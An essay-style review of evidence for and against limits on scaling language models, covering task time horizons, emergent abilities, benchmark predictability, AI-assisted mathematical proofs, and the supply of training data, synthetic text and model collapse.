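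The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and irreversible, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

The two DeepSeek models provide the clearest evidence against LeCun's argument as he states it, in which every token carries a risk of error. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could do only a few additions, while R1 could do more than 100. R1 writes many more tokens before it answers, so by LeCun's formula it should have failed more often.

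Adding numbers is far simpler than most work. Sinha and colleagues say that success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. A model could also split a long sum into parts and add them in any order, which would not work if each step depended on the one before.

### A failure rate per minute of work

METR's time horizons come from more realistic tasks, mostly in software. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for them. An AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

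S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. This is what would happen if a long task consisted of many small ones and failing any of them ruined the whole. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula predicts the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

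People did not fit the formula as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

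Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit Ord's formula well either. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 289 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The model was therefore much less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would make it. On very long tasks, it may be more reliable than the formula predicts. Extending METR's type of curve to tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon gives a success rate of about 31%, compared with 6% under Ord's formula.

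This is a considerable difference for anyone who wants to rely on an agent. If horizons keep doubling every 196 days and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays the same, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon, instead of the 10 or 11 months that Ord's formula implies.

Ord has since changed his mind, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes his later view that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that gets through the early stages becomes less likely to fail in each further minute, the opposite of drifting off course.

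Zhao shows that METR's curves cannot establish this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and about 18 hours on the rest. It would succeed at about 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks, matching METR's figures for Opus 4.5, even though its failure rate stays constant during each task.

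Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. If an agent's failure rate on a task is constant, it is as likely to succeed twice at that task as once at an equally difficult task twice as long. Requiring four successes in four runs should therefore cut the 50% horizon to a quarter. In an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, the horizon shrank by a factor of only about 2.3.

Zhao's estimates for five leading models in METR's original data suggest that the failure rate rises during a task, contrary to both of Ord's views. These estimates depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and the result for METR's newer data depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also notes that the same pattern could arise if human working time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for AI.

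Zhao also mentions a result from Nguyen and Fithian that is easier to interpret. When METR ran a model several times on the same task, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Much of the failure at a given task length therefore seems to come from particular tasks that a model cannot do, and less from random slips.

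### What remains of the argument

LeCun predicts a limit on the length of correct output and specifies what should cause it. Researchers can therefore test his argument, and as a forecast it has done badly. METR's time horizons kept growing while leading models continued to produce one token at a time. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun also predicted that systems able to plan their answers would have a very different design from autoregressive models. Developers instead got large gains by training autoregressive models to reason in text before answering.

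LeCun's argument works better as an account of where models are likely to struggle. A model has to notice a mistake to recover from it, which is much easier when something in the task reveals the mistake. A programmer's tests can expose a bug within seconds, but a wrong assumption in a research plan may go unnoticed for months. Majumdar's theory supports this distinction, because in it a verifier that regularly checks and repairs the output limits the accumulated error. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also gives models little practice at recovering where mistakes are hardest to see.

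A fair test of this narrower claim would combine two proposals. Zhao calls for experiments that observe the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with sums, and Miranda wants to compare models with and without a verifier. Researchers could give an agent increasingly long versions of one programming task, with and without automatic tests. If success fell steeply with length only when the tests were missing, LeCun's argument would hold for unchecked work but not for language models in general.

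## Narayanan and Kapoor: lower prediction error does not guarantee new abilities

The reasoning models Apple's researchers tested failed short River Crossing puzzles that probably appear rarely on the web, which suggests that models do best on problems that are common in their training data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already included this suspicion in a broader case against scaling in *AI Scaling Myths*, a June 2024 essay. They concluded that there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI", meaning AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as any human.

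Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality. Each rung reduces the effort needed to make a computer do something new, and language models that follow instructions are the latest rung. An unknown number of rungs remain before AGI.

Their first argument runs as follows:

1. Scaling laws describe how perplexity falls as developers add parameters, data and computation.
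2. Users care about what a model can do, and perplexity means almost nothing to them.
3. Larger models have gained new abilities so far, but no known regularity shows which abilities will come next, or that they will keep coming.
4. Models may be unable to do much beyond the tasks represented in their training data.
5. If so, more data will stop helping once it contains every task it is ever going to contain.

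Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that good training text is running short, but their argument about prediction error would apply even if text were unlimited. It also provides a mechanism, which many predictions of a plateau lack. They admit that the evidence on whether models can go beyond their training data is incomplete, and say only that they lean towards the sceptical view.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the standard formulas predict only loss. It is still unclear how much we can infer about a model's abilities from its loss, and whether its training data limits it in the way they suspect.

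### Jumps that come from the scoring

Wei and colleagues (2022) drew attention to emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones seem to lack. On tasks that test these abilities, models below a certain size do little better than chance. Anyone who tested only those models would see no trend to extend, so the larger models' ability would surprise them.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the way researchers score a test can create the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

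| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per token from 50% to 70% adds less than three points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds almost 50. On a test of 100 questions, the model with 50% accuracy per token would score zero about nine times in ten, so a researcher would probably conclude that it could not do the task. A test that gave credit for each correct token would show steady progress.

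This makes emergence less mysterious, but the jump still matters to users. A program with one wrong token in ten will probably not run, so a programmer gets little value from the model until its accuracy is high. But a developer who knew how accuracy per token was rising could have predicted when whole answers would start to come out right.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this reply in a footnote. They accept that emergent abilities would be predictable given a measure that changes smoothly, but say that such measures are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills. Later evidence partly supports them. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that scoring a task differently sometimes removes a jump, but cite other research in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent". The skills theory of scaling also gives reason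 to expect some real jumps, since in that theory a model either has a skill or lacks it.

### How well loss predicts performance

Lourie, Hu and Cho's paper is the source of the finding that only 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Its subject is downstream tasks, meaning the things people want a model to do once it has learned to predict text. Other researchers had proposed that performance on such a task, y, depends on prediction error on held-out text, x, through a simple curve such as

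y = a·e^(cx) + b

where a, b and c are constants fitted to small models. If the curve holds, a developer can train a few cheap models, fit the constants and estimate how an expensive model will perform before paying for it.

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that 18 closely followed such a pattern. As prediction improved, performance on the other 28 fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to reveal a clear curve, or showed no trend. The tasks, including the irregular ones, came from well-known benchmarks.

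The results also depended on which text researchers used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large text collections. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, both sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models looked much better for a given loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4 and worse when it was measured on code. This is probably because RedPajama contains code, and training on code can lower a model's loss on code without helping it answer questions in English.

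Results also depended on how researchers ran the test. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, showed a clean trend in one project but not in another that used fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a project whose models had very similar losses, but did show one in a project with a wider range of losses.

The BoolQ case suggests that some of the irregularity comes from the experiments. The models without a visible trend had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, so the 39% figure may not apply to leading systems, which have far more. Lourie and colleagues also took all their data from two projects, and they accept that better methods might make abilities easier to predict. Their count still supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody can assume a law for a given task. It doesn't support a plateau, because the irregular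 tasks include those on which models suddenly improved.

According to the same paper, several research groups have found that models with the same pretraining loss tend to perform about equally well on downstream tasks, even if they differ in number of parameters or training tokens. The essay leaves this finding out. It applies only to models trained on the same data, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Among such models, perplexity indicates a good deal about ability, even though no user would ask for it. But developers can't use it to predict what a model will do at a loss that no model has reached.

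Averaging the loss may discard some of the information needed to predict abilities, since Hu and colleagues got better forecasts from the losses of individual tokens. But their method gives no guarantee about abilities that have not yet appeared on any test.

### Predicting performance from computation

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relates benchmark scores directly to the computation spent on pretraining, without using loss. It draws on results for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. Most of these had received further training after pretraining, as commercial models do.

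Models with the same pretraining computation can get very different scores, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + β log₁₀ C)))

Here C is pretraining computation, y₀ is the lowest score, L is the distance from y₀ to the ceiling, and a and β determine where the curve rises and how steeply. Their fitting method penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for passing below a model's score as for passing the same distance above it. This pushes the curve up towards the best models' scores.

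The estimated top score with 10^24 operations is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions; 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark; and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, more than the intended 2% of new models scored above it.

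This is a modest example of the kind of regularity that the essay said was missing. Zhang and colleagues tested the curve only on amounts of computation that earlier models had already used, because they wanted to avoid extrapolation. The test therefore shows that the best scores are predictable at a familiar scale, but not what ten times the computation would bring. Knowing the amount of computation also improved the predictions less than one might expect. The curve missed the intended share by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a single fixed score that ignored computation.

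On some tests, the ceiling for a given amount of pretraining barely moved over time, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Mathematics was the exception, where the ceiling kept rising because developers learned to get more out of the same pretraining. Models fresh from pretraining were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, a test that demands a lot of knowledge, but far below it on the MATH problems and IFEval. Further training therefore added most where a model had to reason or follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear evidence that leaked questions had inflated leading models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

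### Puzzles that are new to the model

The essay's argument implies a plateau only if models can do little beyond the tasks in their training data. But a new task can be a combination of familiar skills. If the training data teaches 100 separate skills, those skills can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. A model that can combine skills on request, without having seen each combination in training, could handle many more tasks than anyone has written down, and each new skill in the data would add thousands more.

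Narayanan and Kapoor do not say which kind of limit they mean. Their evidence was that language models tended to do poorly on benchmarks that measure how efficiently a system learns to solve unseen tasks. The best-known of these are the ARC-AGI series, which grew out of work by François Chollet, one of the sceptics the essay recommends. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games without instructions, so the solver must discover both the rules and the goal.

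The essay's account of the results was fair in 2024, but scores have since risen sharply. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.50%, on environments that people can solve completely. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

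That last figure, 62.7%, comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, so it is the better one for comparisons with other companies' models. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's working text. The 37-point gap shows how much these scores depend on software outside the model.

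Cost also complicates the comparison. A model can often raise its score by using more inference compute, so the foundation reports the cost per task alongside accuracy. On the original ARC-AGI, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task. Since the essay referred to how efficiently models acquire skills, a high score that required a great deal of computation would only partly answer it. Developers can also practise on the published puzzles, which makes the format familiar even when the rule in a test puzzle is new.

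Even with these caveats, the claim that language models do poorly on unseen tasks of this type does not hold. But developers were adding reinforcement learning, inference compute and better harnesses while the scores rose, so the gains don't show that scaling up pretraining alone would have been enough.

### Open problems in mathematics

An open mathematical problem should be a stricter test of novelty if nobody has published a solution that the model could have learned, but a published solution may have gone unnoticed. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Spektrum's *KI soll erneut ein jahrzehntealtes Mathe-Rätsel geknackt haben* (2025), the model had searched the internet and reproduced solutions that others had overlooked. Days later the company Harmonic said that its system had solved another Erdős problem,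 number 124. Erdős had left out a condition in two of his three papers on the problem, which made it much easier, and the system had proved this easier version.

The claims of 2026 are far larger, and the evidence for them varies. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that the company wrote out its results in full in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Many people consider the solution credible, but it had no formal recognition by late November, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

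Even if the proof is correct, it is uncertain evidence of originality. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already working on the problem with AI, and that OpenAI had taken the same route. Some people accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, but the company strongly denies this. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted that their proof depended on a numerical certificate they had yet to release.

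On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published what it considered significant. OpenAI therefore published nothing on most of the problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI reworked 14 others and published about half of the results without full verification. The total of 722 is therefore a poor measure of how much new mathematics the model proved.

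One result in the batch, OpenAI's "quasi-Riemann" result, received closer attention. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function (an input at which the function equals zero) has real part 1/2, apart from those at the negative even integers. OpenAI's result rules out only zeros with a real part above 7/8. The zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a smooth estimate. For primes up to 10^24, OpenAI's result would limit the error to around 10^21 and the full hypothesis would limit it to around 10^12, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

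Number theorists who have worked through the quasi-Riemann proof found that it links existing concepts, although mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The combination was new to the mathematical literature. This bears directly on the essay's argument because it supports the view that models can combine what they have learned in ways their training data never shows.

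Human mathematicians do not separate recombination from real invention as sharply as a sceptic might. In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. He saw both as reasons to value the problem.

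### The Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, Claude tried and failed to prove the full hypothesis but made progress on a related problem, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. Anthropic described the partial result as an unintended by-product of the attempt and did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before, which was a good reason to want independent checks. They came quickly. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November after establishing four things:

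- The statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had already examined it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a weaker or altered one. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with the statement in Mathlib and found an exact match.
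- The steps are valid. Several separately written programs checked the exported proof, which contained no running code that could interfere with them. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Alpöge's colleagues used Claude to produce a shorter version of the code, about 76,000 lines, that also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking this version on 26 November and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also got favourable results from his own checks. The proof therefore has much stronger independent support than most of OpenAI's October batch. It also confirms OpenAI's weaker quasi-Riemann statement by another route, since the full hypothesis implies it.

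These checks establish that the theorem is true, but they don't show how original the proof is. Experts could not make sense of Alpöge's outline, and one told Quanta Magazine for *Transformation* that only the Lean code gave them reason to take it seriously. Rubinstein has written a 265-page account of the ideas, but parts of it are still missing. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. It also quoted the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was delighted by the result but noted that no human yet fully understood it. Until someone does, nobody can say whether the proof contains new concepts or another unexpected combination of old ones.

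The division of labour makes the result even harder to interpret. In the announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he set out to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right version of the problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude's contributions included the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Quanta Magazine judged that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide. It is strong evidence of what an expert can do with such a model, but less so of what the model would attempt by itself.

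Mathematics also suits AI models unusually well, because a model can try thousands of flawed arguments and keep the one that a checker accepts, which is impossible in most jobs. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the fourth step of the essay's argument would be wrong for fields with reliable checkers but still plausible for work in which nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

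### What the lack of a law permits

Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the common mistake of treating a smooth loss curve as grounds for promising a particular new ability from the next tenfold increase in computation. Later research on downstream tasks mostly supports them, since even the best forecasts cover only known benchmarks or familiar amounts of computation.

The lack of a regularity showing that abilities will keep appearing does not show that they will stop. The case for a plateau therefore depends on the claim about training data, which has weakened considerably since 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that traditional machine-learning models eventually plateau and that language models may do the same. This is an analogy, and even if it holds, the plateau could come at any level of ability, including one above that of human experts.

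Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict of "virtually no chance" is also hard to reconcile with their own history of the field. They write that researchers on each rung of the ladder have been "terrible at predicting how much farther you can go with the current paradigm". If so, a sensible forecast would cover a wide range of outcomes, with some weight on both an early stop and an unexpectedly long run of progress. Their verdict puts almost no weight on a long run.

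The word "alone" makes the verdict hard to refute. Leading developers combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, inference compute and tools, and have no commercial reason to give any of them up. OpenAI has not named the model behind its October results or published the prompts it used, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its success came from size. If a system built this way ever meets the essay's definition of AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor can say that scaling did not produce it alone. They would probably be right, but anyone who had read their verdict as a forecast that AGI was far off would have been misled.

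## Narayanan and Kapoor: training data will run short

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that developers will struggle to keep scaling up pretraining because text is limited. In June 2024 they wrote that companies were already using all the readily available sources. They expected new sources to add little and doubted that models could write useful training text in bulk. Self-play, in which a system learns from games against itself, had worked very well in Go, but they thought it would suit few other fields.

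Narayanan and Kapoor considered it meaningless to ask when companies will "run out" of data, because more is always available at a price. The price rises as companies use up the easy sources and copyright holders demand payment. On this view, companies stop adding training data when more text costs more than it is worth. The mechanism is clear, and researchers can measure much of it.

### What YouTube would add

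Narayanan and Kapoor give YouTube, which has about 150 billion minutes of video, as an example of a disappointing new source. They don't give a speech rate, but it is reasonable to assume 195 tokens, or roughly 150 words, a minute. If people talked through every minute, the transcripts would contain about 29 trillion tokens, nearly twice the 15 trillion used to train Meta's Llama 3.

Much of YouTube is music, still images or video game footage. If a quarter of the minutes contained usable speech, the total would fall to about 7 trillion tokens. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that removing duplicates and poor material would then cut it at least tenfold, leaving at most 0.7 trillion, or 5% of Llama 3's training text. Even if every minute contained speech, a tenfold cut would leave only a fifth of what Llama 3 used, so their conclusion about transcripts holds.

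It does not cover the pictures. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, count one second of video as about 30 tokens of text. At that rate, YouTube would hold 270 trillion tokens. But it is uncertain how much a model can learn about writing or reasoning from video, and Epoch's researchers did not think that images and video would prevent a shortage.

### The stock of public text

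Epoch's researchers have made the best-known estimates of how much text exists. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) starts from the size of Google's index, which it puts at about 250 billion pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. These figures give about 440 trillion tokens, and a simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion.

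| Source | Estimated tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms and messages | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |
| Images, converted to text tokens | 300 trillion | not given |
| Video, converted to text tokens | 1,350 trillion | not given |

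Villalobos and colleagues then judged that only 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough for training. They also allowed for developers using the same text several times. These adjustments gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach about 330 trillion tokens four years later. The median estimate for when the stock runs out is therefore 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. It would run out sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run.

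The forecast date for running out of text has changed before. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, most likely in 2024. They assumed that about half of it came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than curated collections, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. Evidence that models can benefit from repeated text raised it by a further factor of two to five. Researchers still use the estimate published in 2024, though *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) quotes only its earliest date, 2026.

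These figures partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. If 10% to 40% of Common Crawl is usable, it yields 13 to 52 trillion tokens. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, which is near the bottom of that range, so developers were close to using up the text that anyone can download. The whole indexed web would yield several times more, but someone would have to collect it first.

Beyond that, text becomes expensive, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Using private messages and text from closed platforms would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would violate people's privacy on a huge scale. Paying people to write would be slow. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

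### Using the same text again

Repeating text is cheaper than acquiring new text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much extra passes through the training set, called epochs, improve a model. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion different tokens.

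They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−r/15))

U is the number of unique tokens, and r is the number of repeats after the first epoch.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U | 1 × U |
| 4 | 4 × U | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 16 × U | 10.5 × U |
| 64 | 64 × U | 15.8 × U |

However many times the text is repeated in training, the benefit can't exceed that of training on 16 times as much unique text. Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for repetition, so multiplying it by 16 would count the benefit twice.

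The formula also assumes that repetition never does harm, but a model can overfit, learning peculiarities of its training text that make it worse at predicting other text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated runs with models of the same size that had read the same text once. About a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss than the single reading. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in models trained on 300. Leading developers often train well beyond 20 tokens per parameter, so they may be able to repeat text more often than the usual advice of four epochs suggests.

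Developers can also train differently when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited training data to 200 million tokens but set no limit on computation. With standard settings, loss eventually rose as they added epochs or parameters. Larger models kept improving once they raised weight decay, which discourages overfitting, to as much as 30 times its usual level. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that strong weight decay cut their measure of overfitting by about 70%.

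Kim and colleagues gained more from ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns from the same text, and averaging reduces their individual errors. The researchers estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best loss their combined method could reach. An ensemble takes more computation to run than a single model, but they trained one small model to imitate an ensemble and kept 83% of the benefit. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens outperformed a model trained the usual way on all 73 billion.

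Baron and colleagues found the same pattern with 100 million tokens. Under an earlier recipe, the predicted loss began to rise once the training budget passed a modest level. With better settings and ensembles, loss kept falling as the budget grew, and perplexity ended 14% lower.

Nobody has shown publicly that these gains hold at the scale of leading models. Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens, one 75,000th of Llama 3's training set. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* used up to 400 million unique tokens and describes its experiments as small compared with leading models. Even a fivefold saving in data at every scale would delay the shortage by less than two years if training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year.

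### Text that models rewrite

Narayanan and Kapoor saw synthetic data, meaning text written by models, as a way to fill specific gaps in training data, such as mathematics, code or languages with little written material. They thought developers were not using it to increase the volume of training data, and perhaps could not. They pointed to Nvidia's Nemotron 340B, a model designed to generate training data, mainly to help align other models.

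Developers have since used synthetic text on a much larger scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Nvidia project rephrased two trillion tokens, and that the pretraining data for several recent models included hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Models produce most of this text by rewriting web pages, for example as tables or lists of questions and answers.

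Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, to see when synthetic data helps. Models trained only on rephrased text did no better than models trained on web text. But models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the training budget was large. "Textbooks" written by a model were less useful, and training on them alone gave a notably higher loss.

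Niklaus and colleagues compared ways of rewriting web pages by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on equal parts web text and rewritten text, then averaging their scores on 12 benchmarks. The best web collection scored 13.8. Rewriting pages as mathematical word problems raised the score to 15.3, and rewriting them as tables raised it to 14.8. Most older rewriting methods they tried did no better than the best web collection. A rewriting model with 1 billion parameters worked about as well as one with 27 billion, so the benefit probably does not come mainly from a stronger model passing on its knowledge.

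In one of their comparisons, a model trained entirely on high-quality pages scored 11.8. Replacing half of those pages with rewritten versions of low-quality ones raised the score to 13.0. Developers normally discard most web text, so rewriting it could recover part of what Epoch's estimate leaves out.

Some of the gain may come from training text that looks like the tests. The table format greatly improved scores on questions about a passage but lowered them on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model picks sensible endings. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that "mindless generation" would not match good human text, since purely synthetic training did worse than mixtures, but wrong to doubt that synthetic data could usefully add to the amount of training data.

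### Model collapse

A stronger objection to synthetic text is that models trained repeatedly on the output of other models might deteriorate. Kang and colleagues credit Ilia Shumailov and colleagues with formalising this effect, known as model collapse. It develops in stages:

1. A model learns from a finite sample of human text, in which some rare expressions appear too seldom or not at all.
2. The model writes the training text for its successor. This is another finite sample, so more rare expressions drop out by chance.
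3. The successor trains only on that text and cannot learn what is no longer there.
4. Further rounds repeat the loss and add each model's own errors, so the text becomes more uniform and less realistic.

Suppose an expression appears in one sentence in 1,000, and each model in a chain writes 1,000 sentences to train the next. The chance that the expression is missing from a given set is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Once it disappears, no later model in the chain can learn it.

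The usual reply is that collapse depends on replacing human text instead of adding to it. Let V be the variance (the average squared error) that one round of sampling introduces into the estimated frequency of an expression. If every new set replaces the last, the errors accumulate, and after ten sets the variance is about 10V. If developers keep all the earlier sets, the tenth makes up only a tenth of the total and shifts the frequency a tenth as much. The variance is then

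V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) = 1.55V

and it never exceeds 1.65V, however many sets they add. This calculation covers only chance errors. If every model avoids the same expressions, adding its text to the pile will still make them rarer.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the problem. Kang and colleagues describe earlier work in which a training set that was only 1% synthetic harmed a small model trained on children's stories. In their own experiments, rephrased text caused no damage, but mixtures containing model-written textbooks showed some of the predicted harm, especially with small training sets. They tested only one generation of models, so their results cannot rule out a slow decline over many. The reply also assumes that developers can identify human text. This will become harder as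 models write more of the web, though developers can keep older copies of the web.

### Training signal from a checker

Rewriting existing text can teach a model little beyond what the text and the rewriting model already contain. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can teach it more, because the checker supplies new information about which attempts work.

Suppose a developer gives a model a programming task with tests, and the model solves it 2% of the time. If it writes 64 programs, there is a 73% chance that at least one will pass. Training then makes the choices in the successful programs more likely and those in the failures less likely. The model may solve similar tasks 5% of the time in the next round, which gives it more successes to learn from. Nobody has to write a solution, but a person or another program has to supply the task and the tests.

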